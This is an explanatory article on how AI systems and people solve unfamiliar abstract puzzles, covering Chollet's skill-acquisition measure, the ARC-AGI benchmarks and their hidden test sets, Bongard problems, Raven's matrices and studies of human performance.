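# Abstraction and novel problem solving in AI: how machines and people solve puzzles they have not seen before

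## What it means to solve a new problem, and how ARC tests it

Abstraction is the ability to see what several cases have in common and ignore their differences. Novel problem solving uses that ability on a problem the solver does not already know how to solve, as when a child learns a card game by watching two rounds. Psychologists call this fluid intelligence and distinguish it from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and practised skills a person already has. Researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether a machine can also find the rule behind a puzzle it has never seen from a few examples, and then apply it.

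The best-known tests of this are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC; "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, was added to the name later. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he founded with Mike Knoop in April 2024, now maintains the series and runs yearly competitions on it. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of small puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of games that come without instructions. Ordinary people solve the grid puzzles without training. AI systems made little progress on them for five years, but the strongest models now solve most of them.

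### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

ARC grew out of a criticism of how AI researchers measured progress. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at any one task is a poor measure, because engineers can raise a system's score without improving its ability to handle something new. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program or give it unlimited practice. ARC Prize says developers can "buy" skill in this way. A chess engine, for example, beats every human player but cannot play draughts. Its rating reflects its skill at chess and the work of its engineers, but doesn't show how well it would handle a game nobody had prepared it for.

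One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play, using only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it within days, and it could not adapt to their strategies.

Chollet distinguishes a skill from the process that produces skills, and calls the process intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, after accounting for its starting knowledge (priors), the amount of practice it had (experience), and how far the tasks are from that practice (generalisation difficulty). He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency.

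### The formula

Chollet gives the definition a mathematical form with the help of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Write H(x) for that length, and H(x | y) for the length when the program may consult y for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill, θ, at some task. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material. Then:

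P (priors) = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | system at the start)] / H(Sol)

E (experience) = sum over all practice steps t of [H(Sol | system at t) − H(Sol | system at t, new data at t)] / H(Sol)

GD (generalisation difficulty) = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the system holds before it begins. E adds up, step by step, how much the incoming data could still tell it. GD is the share of the solution that remains to be found by someone who has already mastered the practice material in the simplest possible way. (Chollet's own prose at one point calls GD the share which the practice solution explains. His formula gives the share left unexplained, and the argument needs the latter.) The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

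I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where C is one possible course of practice that brings the system up to the required skill, p(C) is the probability of that course, and ω is a weight that puts different tasks on a common scale. In words: take the skill reached, multiply it by how much of the solution the practice did not give away, divide by what the system knew plus what it was told, and average. If the simplest way to master the practice material also passes the exam, GD is zero, and the task adds nothing to the total however well the system performs.

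For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, with ω and θ both set to 1, GD at 0.5 and priors at 0.1. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4, so its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner needs 0.9, so its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The quick learner scores twice as high on Chollet's measure, although the two would score the same on an ordinary test.

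E measures information, so an example that the system has already absorbed adds nothing when it is repeated. An example the system failed to understand counts each time, because it could still teach the system something, which is why the slow learner's total rises. The formula leaves out time, electricity and computing power, though Chollet mentions them as other kinds of efficiency that one could measure. The ARC Prize Foundation later moved in that direction, and since ARC-AGI-2 it has published the cost per task beside every score. It does so because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* explains, a brute-force search with unlimited time would eventually solve the puzzles without any intelligence.

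Nobody can compute the formula, because it is a theorem that no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program for a given thing. Faster computers would not help. Even without the theorem, somebody would have to write down the initial state of a human being, including everything evolution put there. Chollet concedes that priors are hard to quantify and that in practice a computable approximation would have to replace the exact quantities. His better reply is that a test does not need the numbers if its designer holds them constant. When the designer writes down which priors the test assumes, restricts the test to those, gives every solver the same few examples of each problem, and makes each problem new, the solvers' scores become comparable even though P, E and GD remain unknown.

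ARC is Chollet's attempt to build such a test. An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, and it does not give a value for I, his formal measure of intelligence. Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that it does not measure the generalisation difficulty of its own tasks. The score is a convincing way to compare two people, or a person and a program written from scratch. It is weaker for a language model that has read a large part of the internet, because the model's experience before the test is large and unknown, and the test's designer cannot hold it constant.

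Some also doubt the definition itself. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. If that is right, ARC is still useful as a test of that manifestation, but a high score would not necessarily mean general intelligence.

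### What an ARC task looks like

The priors that ARC allows are basic notions that every solver is supposed to have, drawn from developmental psychology and chiefly from Elizabeth Spelke's work on Core Knowledge. Objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact. Some things are agents with goals. Small quantities can be counted, compared and added. Shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, and stay the same shape when rotated. Children typically acquire these notions before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). ARC excludes language, letters, historical facts and cultural conventions. Because machines do not acquire the notions by growing up, the foundation publishes training tasks that together use all the Core Knowledge a solver will need, and developers may use these tasks to build or train the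 notions into a system. Chollet was not sure that his list was right or that the puzzles captured it well.

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, each an input and its output, and then a new input for which the solver must supply the output. There are usually three demonstration pairs and one test input. A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours, which people see on a screen and computer files store as the integers 0 to 9. The solver must decide how large the output grid is and then fill every cell. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, an answer is correct only if every cell is right. Chollet's original rules gave the solver three attempts at each test input, and the present rules give both people and machines two. Random guessing is very unlikely to work,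 since even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways.

Here is a task simpler than nearly all real ARC tasks, shown as a program receives it. The number 0 stands for the black background, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green.

```
                  input      output

demonstration 1   0 1 0      1 1 1
                  0 0 0      0 0 0
                  0 0 0      0 0 0

demonstration 2   0 0 0      0 0 0
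                  0 0 0      0 0 0
                  2 0 0      2 2 2

test              0 0 0
                  0 0 3        ?
                  0 0 0
```

A person sees at once that the coloured cell spreads along its row, and answers with a green middle row: 0 0 0, then 3 3 3, then 0 0 0. But other rules also fit the two demonstrations. In both, the coloured cell lies in an outer row, so the rule could be "colour the top or the bottom edge, whichever the cell is on", which gives no answer when the cell is in the middle. It could also be "blue fills row 1 and red fills row 3", which gives no answer for green. The test input differs from the demonstrations in just these two respects, colour and row, and a solver has to recognise them as accidental. Puzzles of this kind test abstraction because the solver must choose among rules that all fit the examples.

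A solver can arrive at the green row in two broad ways, induction and transduction. Induction means first stating a rule or program that fits the examples, then running it on the new input. Here the solver would write "find the coloured cell and fill its row with its colour", confirm that this turns both demonstration inputs into their outputs, and apply it to the green cell. Transduction means predicting the output directly, without stating a rule. A neural network that takes in the five grids and outputs the nine numbers of the answer one after another is using transduction, whatever happens inside it. Anyone can check a stated rule against the demonstrations before using an attempt, but a grid predicted without a rule can't be checked this way.

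### Why some tasks stay hidden

A puzzle is new to a solver only the first time they see it. Anyone can download the public ARC tasks with their answers, so any model trained on internet text may have already seen them. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that the test-taker must not know what the test will be. The foundation therefore divides the tasks by who is allowed to see them.

Anyone can use the public set for training and for trying out ideas. The semi-private set consists of hidden tasks that the foundation sends to companies' models to produce official scores. Because those models run on the companies' own computers, the foundation requires the companies to agree not to retain any data. It admits that some leakage is still possible over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. The foundation never sends the private set to the companies and uses it only in competitions,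 where contestants submit programs that run offline. By ARC Prize's count, ARC-AGI-1 has 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 private ones and, since mid-2024, 100 semi-private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 tasks in each of its three evaluation sets.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. Part of that gap is overfitting, which means fitting a system to the particular tasks its developer worked with. But the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were also easier, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and nobody has separated the two effects.

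Contestants can tailor their programs to the test tasks even when the tasks are hidden. The four competitions between 2020 and 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals almost nothing about the tasks, but thousands of scores let contestants learn which changes to a program happen to help on those 100.

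A more recent worry is that a company can train a model for the hidden tasks even if none of them leak. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could work. The company has a model invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the process until it has millions. The training data then contains puzzles similar to the hidden ones, so the model has little to work out on the spot. In Chollet's terms, its skill comes from experience. The foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not, and offers one piece of evidence. In its reasoning on a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only integers and did not mention ARC or its colours. The colour code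 is a convention of the public ARC material, so the model had evidently absorbed a good deal of that material. This does not prove that its score depended on the material, and it is no evidence that the hidden tasks had leaked.

### How ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder

By the time the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the first version had other faults besides its overused private set. The best program of 2020 solved only 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and Knoop's team found that all of that year's entries together had solved 49%. Most of those entries used brute force, trying enormous numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one happened to reproduce the examples. So about half of the benchmark rewarded computing power more than abstraction. Capable people also solved over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so their scores could not separate good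 solvers from very good ones.

The new version of ARC keeps the format and the Core Knowledge priors. Its designers removed every task that a competition entry had solved in 2020 from the evaluation sets, and wrote new ones with larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle. They compared the candidate tasks by eye and removed any that a program written for another task would probably also solve. Chollet and colleagues describe four ways in which the new tasks are harder. All four involve combining simple ideas, which they call compositional generalisation.

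Many tasks combine several rules. One asks the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects outside it and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In other tasks the solver must place objects one after another, because the position of each depends on how the previous one landed. Some rules depend on context. In one puzzle the solver must stack shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. The row-filling puzzle would be of this sort if a grey cell in the corner meant "fill the column instead". Other tasks use symbols whose meaning is set within the puzzle. In one, small coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. ARC Prize reports that the leading AI systems had particular trouble with these tasks, checking the figures for symmetry and mirroring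 but never treating them as signs for something else.

The foundation also tested the tasks on people, which it had not done systematically for ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 members of the public tried candidate tasks in San Diego, and a task entered the evaluation sets only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The designers then distributed the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. With sets of equal difficulty, a higher score on the public tasks points to overfitting. This was harder to infer from the comparison of 39% with 17%, because those sets had not been matched for difficulty.

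The redesigned benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, was at first almost too hard for AI systems. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers), solved 53% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and 3% of those of ARC-AGI-2. The designers regard anything under 5% as noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that every family of method lost a half to two thirds of its score between the two versions, and concluded that AI systems have a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That is hard to accept as a general law, because the survey's own figures for February 2026 show that Gemini 3 Deep Think, the leader at the time, scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

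## Bongard problems and Raven's matrices

Researchers tested machines on abstract visual puzzles long before ARC. The two best-known kinds are Bongard problems, which a Soviet computer scientist designed for machines, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test for people. Vahdati and colleagues note that Chollet drew on Raven's test when he designed ARC. Work on both kinds showed that a machine's score is hard to interpret. A machine can answer correctly without finding the intended rule, and when it fails, it may have misread the pictures or missed the rule.

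### Bongard's hundred problems

Mikhail Bongard published 100 puzzles in 1967, in an appendix to a book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for computer vision. Each consists of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left share a property that none of those on the right has, and the solver must say in words how the two sides differ. In problem 8, the shapes in the left-hand drawings are all on the right side of their frames and those in the right-hand drawings are all on the left, regardless of outline.

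As in an ARC task, several rules may fit the pictures, and the solver has to choose the one the designer probably meant. Often the solver must also work out which features to look at. Problem 19 separates shapes with a horizontal "neck" from shapes with a vertical one, and few people start out looking for necks. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) treats this need to define new features for each puzzle as the essence of a Bongard problem. Programs made slow progress. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that built rules from a formal language of visual concepts and ranked them by probability. Its top-ranked rules agreed reasonably well with Bongard's own solutions, but only on a subset of 35 problems.

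### How people find a missing panel

The psychologist John Raven introduced his matrices in 1936. Each is a square of nine panels with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks it from a set of options, usually eight. In one example, modelled on a problem in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), every panel holds a shape with a line through it.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
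|---|---|---|
| diamond, dark vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
| square, clear horizontal line | triangle, dark horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| triangle, striped slanting line | diamond, clear slanting line | ? |

Each row contains one diamond, one square and one triangle, and one dark, one striped and one clear line. The direction of the line stays the same along a row. So the missing panel is a square with a dark slanting line. Some of the wrong options in Raven's test satisfy only some of the rules, so a person who notices only the rule about shapes might choose a square with the wrong line.

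This is one of the easiest problems in the test. Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while they solved 34 problems. The students made between 2 and 20 errors each, but they all worked the same way. They compared panels two at a time, went back over the same row repeatedly, and stated the rules one by one, several seconds apart. The number of rules in a problem accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems.

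Carpenter and colleagues concluded that good solvers are better than poor ones at finding abstract rules and at keeping track of many goals at once. To test the second ability, they gave 45 students both Raven's test and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another and must remember a growing list of intermediate goals. They taught everyone the strategy beforehand, so that nobody had to discover it. Errors on the two tests still had a correlation of 0.77, close to the typical correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. They accept that the Tower also takes some abstraction, because the player has to recognise where the strategy applies.

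They also wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. A computer could therefore do Raven's test at student level in 1990, but the researchers had given the programs symbolic descriptions of each panel and had built into the median program the four types of rule it would use. In Chollet's terms, the median program's skill came almost entirely from its priors. The researchers thought it safe to leave out vision because their students had no trouble recognising squares and lines, but that assumption is much less safe for machines.

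### Matrices by the million

A hand-drawn test has a few dozen problems, far too few to train a neural network. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote a program that generates matrices, and named the resulting dataset Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). For each puzzle, the program picks one to four combinations of a relation (such as "increases along the row"), an object type (shapes or lines) and an attribute (such as size, colour or number). It then chooses values that obey the relations and draws the panels. The training set has 1.2 million puzzles. Each puzzle has eight answer options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

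The team's best network, which compared panels in pairs and scored each option separately, solved 62.6% of new puzzles of the same general kind as those in training. It solved 64.4% when the sizes and shades in the test fell between those it had trained on, but only 17.2% when they fell outside that range. In another version, the training puzzles included no rules about the colour of shapes, although they applied the same rules to the colour of lines. The network scored exactly 12.5% on that test. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who understood the rule for lines would almost certainly apply it to shapes. Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes behind each puzzle raised its ordinary score to 76.9%, but did not help with values outside the training range, where it scored 15.5%.

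Within two years, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) raised the score from 62.6% to 98.0% in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*. The network had far more practice than any person gets before taking Raven's test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new family of puzzles.

### Picking the answer without the question

Barrett and colleagues also trained a network on the eight options alone, without the matrix it would need to work out the rule. It scored 22.4%, above the 12.5% expected by chance, so the options themselves contained clues to the answer. These clues were weak in PGM but much stronger in RAVEN, a second machine-generated set that Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, with more varied layouts and with labels describing the structure of each picture.

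RAVEN had a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answers on a test for reasons other than the intended one. The shortcut came from the way the dataset's program made the wrong options. It took the right answer and changed one attribute, and did this seven times. Suppose the right answer is a large black square. The seven wrong options might then be:

- a large black circle, a large black triangle and a large black pentagon (shape changed)
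- a small black square and a medium black square (size changed)
- a large white square and a large grey square (colour changed)

Count over all eight options. Six are large, six are black and five are square. Someone who picks the most common size, the most common colour and the most common shape arrives at the large black square without looking at the matrix. Networks that saw only the options learned to do this and solved most of RAVEN. A network that scores each option separately, as Barrett's did, cannot easily count in this way. Some later designs compared the options with one another. One was CoPINet, which *Analogical and Relational Reasoning with Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) lists among the leading methods of the time, and whose name refers to contrast. The idea was reasonable, since people learn from contrasts too, but it made the shortcut easy to find. (People also turn to the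 options when they are stuck. On the harder problems, Carpenter's lower-scoring students sometimes looked through them before they had found a rule.)

I-RAVEN, which followed in 2021, kept RAVEN's matrices and replaced the options. Its program chooses three attributes of the correct answer and one alternative value for each, and the eight options are all the possible combinations. If the choices are large or small, black or white, and square or circle, each value appears in four options, so counting values does not reveal the answer. Networks that saw only the options fell to about chance. Networks that saw the whole puzzle also scored far lower than they had on RAVEN, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from the shortcut. Later networks with more specialised designs did well on I-RAVEN, again after training on large numbers of its puzzles.

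I-RAVEN-X makes the puzzles harder by lengthening each row from three panels to ten and allowing an attribute to take up to a thousand values. The model receives the panels as numbers in text. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved most I-RAVEN puzzles in this form, but it dropped to near chance on I-RAVEN-X when the testers also added irrelevant attributes and made the values uncertain. Since there were no pictures to misread, the errors came from reasoning, or at least from handling a long and noisy input.

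### Vision-language models on Bongard problems

The networks in the PGM and RAVEN studies were trained on the same kinds of puzzles they were tested on. Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are trained on general material and can be given a puzzle without special preparation. Wüst and colleagues gave Bongard's 100 problems to eight such models. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, GPT-4o 25, and the three open-weight models between 7 and 16. Twenty people completed the same study, and they solved about 47 on average, with a best score of 68.

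The models and the people were better at different kinds of problems. On problems about a geometrical concept, such as convex against concave, o1 solved about 77% and people 54%. On problems about the position of things, no model reached 25%, while the best human participants solved more than 60%. No model solved Problem 8, which separates shapes on the right from shapes on the left. One model's answer was symmetry and another's was curved lines.

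Multiple choice again made the task look easier. o1 found the right pair of rules for 91 problems when it chose from ten pairs, but for only 57 when it chose from all 100. A model can eliminate nine poor options with only a rough idea of what the pictures show.

Other researchers have built larger collections, partly because 100 old problems are few and partly because models may have seen them. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, list the main ones:

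| Collection | Pictures | Problems | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-LOGO (2020) | drawings by a program | 12,000 | shapes the same / different |
| Bongard HOI (2022) | photographs | 53,000 | a person driving a car / not |
| Bongard-OpenWorld (2024) | photographs | 1,010 | the top of a snow-covered mountain / not |
| Bongard-RWR (2025) | photographs | 60 | arrows pointing in different directions / the same one |
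| Bongard-RWR+ (2025) | AI-generated, photograph-like | 5,400 | as in Bongard-RWR |

The last two express Bongard's abstract rules in realistic scenes, and they are harder for models than the photographs of everyday situations. On Bongard-RWR+, Pawlonka and colleagues asked four open-weight models which side a new picture belonged to. All four scored between 48% and 50%, and guessing would give 50%. A simple program that compared the new picture with the others by overall similarity scored 52%. When the models worked from a model's written descriptions of the pictures instead, they scored between 51% and 58%. The best of the four chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options and 57% from sixteen. It did well on rules about shape and size and badly on rules about rotation and angle.

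### Seeing or reasoning

Models do better when the pictures are described in words, which suggests that some of their errors come from misperceiving the pictures. Wüst and colleagues tested this more directly by giving each model the correct rule and asking it to sort every picture by that rule. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted all the pictures correctly in only 30 of the 100 problems. When shown spirals, Claude and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" almost every time.

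But o1 often saw the pictures well enough to come up with the right rule and did not choose it. When Wüst and colleagues asked for a list of possible rules, o1 included the right one for 72 problems, though it had solved only 44 by the same standard. The stronger models even solved many problems whose pictures they could not sort correctly. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the whole set of pictures without checking it against each one. They also acknowledge that the problems may be in the training data.

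Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorisation by swapping the two sides of each problem, which barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy (83.5% before, 83.8% after). This is a weak check, because they had given the model the rule, leaving it little to remember. Their main experiment tested a remedy for the failure to check. A model proposes up to twelve rules for a problem and writes short programs that test each rule on the pictures. For a rule such as "elongated against compact", it leaves the threshold unset, and an automatic search finds the value that best separates the two sides. If no program classifies at least 90% of the example pictures correctly, the model judges the pictures in words instead. With this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from solving 44 problems to 51, a little above the human average, and GPT-4o went from 24 to 31. Both kinds of failure remained. In problem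 75, where a triangle lies on the hollow side of an arc, the models could recognise triangles and hollows separately but never proposed the combination.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026) separates the two causes more cleanly. Its 16 open-weight models had to learn a visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. In one version they received a correct written description of every picture, so they had nothing to misread. Ten of the models still scored only between 0.46 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet nearly all of them could apply a rule almost perfectly once they had it. Finding the rule was therefore the larger obstacle for most of them. However, Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the Gemma models, gained slightly more from perfect descriptions than from perfect reasoning, and all but the smallest size of InternVL model were limited mainly by sight.

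The strongest models of late 2026 still misread pictures too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception with 2,876 questions that have no hidden rules to find. Eight models left 16% of the questions unanswered or wrong in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which the testers added afterwards, still trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour and on recognising abstract concepts in pictures.

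## How people solve ARC puzzles, and how well

Researchers compare AI systems with people on ARC, but the human scores they quote vary widely. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) listed human scores of 100% and 60% in the same table. Both are accurate, but they measure different things.

Human performance on ARC can be measured in three ways. Solvability is the share of tasks solved by at least some of the ten or so people who try each one. The average score is the share of tasks that a typical participant solves. A panel score treats a group as a single test-taker, which gets credit for a task if at least one or two members solve it. Solvability and panel scores come from the same counts and are often equal. When a table lists either one beside a single AI model's score, readers may mistake it for what one person can do.

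A panel can score much higher than its average member. Suppose ten people try each task and each has a 40% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The average score is then 40%. If the panel gets credit for a task when at least two people solve it, its expected score is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 95%. With twenty people of the same ability, it would be over 99.9%.

### Scores on the three versions

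Most of the human figures come from three studies. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on all 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*. Chollet and colleagues tested people on the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers that benchmark's games.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,729 online workers | 407 members of the public, mostly in San Diego | 458 members of the public in San Francisco |
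| Pay | $10, plus a possible $1 | $115 to $150, plus $5 per solved task | about $130, plus $5 per finished game |
| Attempts that counted | three | two | one |
| Average score | 76.2% (training tasks), 64.2% (public evaluation tasks) | 62% of attempts on all candidate tasks | 42% of plays of the public games |
| Solvability | 98.8%, by at least one person | 100%, by at least two people | 100%, by at least two people |

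The online workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each received five random tasks and learned after every attempt whether it was right. They solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks within one attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The present ARC rules allow two attempts, so 60.2% is the fair comparison for a model, but ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists 64.2% as a two-attempt score. The same table lists a panel score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, described as based on at least two people per task. That score probably comes from H-ARC too, where at least one person solved 97.8% of the evaluation tasks within two attempts.

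Individual scores also varied widely around the average. About a third of the workers solved every evaluation task they received, and a sixth solved none. Of the 400 evaluation tasks, 22 were solved by everyone who tried them, and five were solved by no one.

The 62% average for ARC-AGI-2 includes candidate tasks that the designers later rejected. Among the tasks they kept, people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when every task has equal weight. Even these figures may overstate how well people do on the evaluation sets, because the designers put the tasks that most people found easy into the training set. The 100% is not any one person's score, since the average participant attempted about 33 test inputs and each evaluation set has 120 tasks. In addition, about a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test input, and a participant helped a task qualify by solving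 any one of them.

### What "100% solvable" means for the games

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two of about ten first-time players finished all the levels of each game. The designers tested 414 candidate games on the public and sent back for revision any that fewer than two people finished, so the figure had to be 100%. By contrast, the 98.8% solvability figure for ARC-AGI-1 was an empirical result, because LeGris and colleagues tested tasks that already existed.

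According to *ARC-AGI-3*, players started each game knowing which actions were available but not the rules or the goal. They had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wind up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's later account reports 458.

Results for the 25 public games show that a figure of 100% can cover very different completion rates. All ten players finished the game r11l, while only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. Altogether, people finished 145 of 342 plays, the 42% in the table. Many of the others came close. At least nine of the 14 players of bp35 completed seven or more of its nine levels. The public games were designed to be easier than the hidden ones, so people probably finish the hidden ones less often.

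An AI system scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 if it completes every level in about as few moves as the median player who completed that level. Most participants would score well below 100%, because they left more than half of the public games unfinished.

### Are paid volunteers a fair yardstick?

LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages reflect what internet workers typically do at a given rate of pay, not human ability as such. Workers earned $10 whether or not they solved anything, and at most $1 more for correct answers. Of the 946 people who began the evaluation tasks, 242 left without finishing their set. Counting the tasks they skipped as failed would lower the average from 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

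Scores also depend on how people are recruited. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave the same 75 ARC training tasks to two groups. Forty people recruited through a university job board, who were paid $30 and supervised on a video call, solved 89.5% of them. A group of 220 Mechanical Turk workers solved 80.1%, even after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten or fewer. The two groups used slightly different interfaces, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap. Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who first checked the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and solved all of them between them, but two such testers are not a representative sample of the public.

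The participants in California received much more money, but their pay could also discourage effort. Someone who earns $5 per solved puzzle in a 90-minute session can earn more by skipping the hard ones. Some ARC-AGI-3 players skipped so often that the foundation excluded their sessions. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, any task that a participant looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it after that lowered the average.

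ARC's basic claim depends only on ordinary people being able to solve the puzzles. Chollet designed them to require no more than notions that everybody has. If a group of ten strangers with little reason to try hard nearly always includes someone who finds the answer, then the puzzles are within ordinary human reach, and a more motivated group would only strengthen the case. Chollet and colleagues also found no clear relationship between success on ARC-AGI-2 and occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles, which is some evidence that their participants' backgrounds did not produce the result.

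This is a good way to judge whether people can solve the puzzles, but not whether a model has overtaken people, since that claim depends on averages. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, above every average in the human study. But those averages are low partly because some participants gave up early, and a careful person with plenty of time might still do better.

### Concepts as short programs

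In one influential account from cognitive science, people get from a few examples to a rule by inferring a short program that could have produced the examples. The best-known demonstration is *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, which used handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After seeing an unfamiliar letter once, people can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting, whereas neural networks of the time typically needed many examples.

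Their model represents a character as a program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the basic pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to the earlier ones. Running it several times, with a little random wobble, gives several versions of the same letter. When the model sees one image, it looks for programs that are probable by Bayes' rule:

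P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

Here P(image | program) is the probability that the program would produce the image, and P(program) is how plausible the program was beforehand. A letter T could come from a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts at its middle, or from four short strokes that happen to meet. Both programs reproduce the picture, but the two-stroke program has the higher prior probability, so the model prefers it. To recognise a new drawing, the model checks how well the program inferred from the first drawing explains the new one. In a test of picking the matching character out of 20, people were wrong 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%.

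The model had a lot of help. The researchers specified the form of the programs, and the model had learned typical pen movements from recordings of 30 other alphabets. According to Melanie Mitchell's review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the main obstacle to using the approach more widely is that a person has to supply suitable building blocks and a grammar for every new kind of problem. That is feasible for handwriting, where every character consists of pen strokes, but there is no agreed list of the operations that ARC tasks might need.

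### What people do with a grid

In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) examined whether the program account fits people's behaviour on ARC. They gave 95 Mechanical Turk workers ten tasks each, drawn from 40 of the smaller training tasks, and recorded every change the workers made to their grids. The workers solved 83.8% of the tasks within three attempts. They spent 36 seconds on average before their first action and about three minutes on a whole task.

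In one puzzle, the solver must line up a red object and a yellow one with a blue one. The participants clicked in many different orders, but their grids kept passing through the same few intermediate states, which usually showed whole objects in place. Some people drew the objects one at a time, while others copied the input and then moved the objects. They seem to have planned in terms of objects rather than cells, which fits the idea that objects are among the priors people bring to the puzzles.

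The participants also wrote the rules in words after submitting an answer. They used a wide vocabulary, including "Tetris" and "flower", and a couple called a cell beside a box its "tail". Tasks with longer descriptions had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.50).

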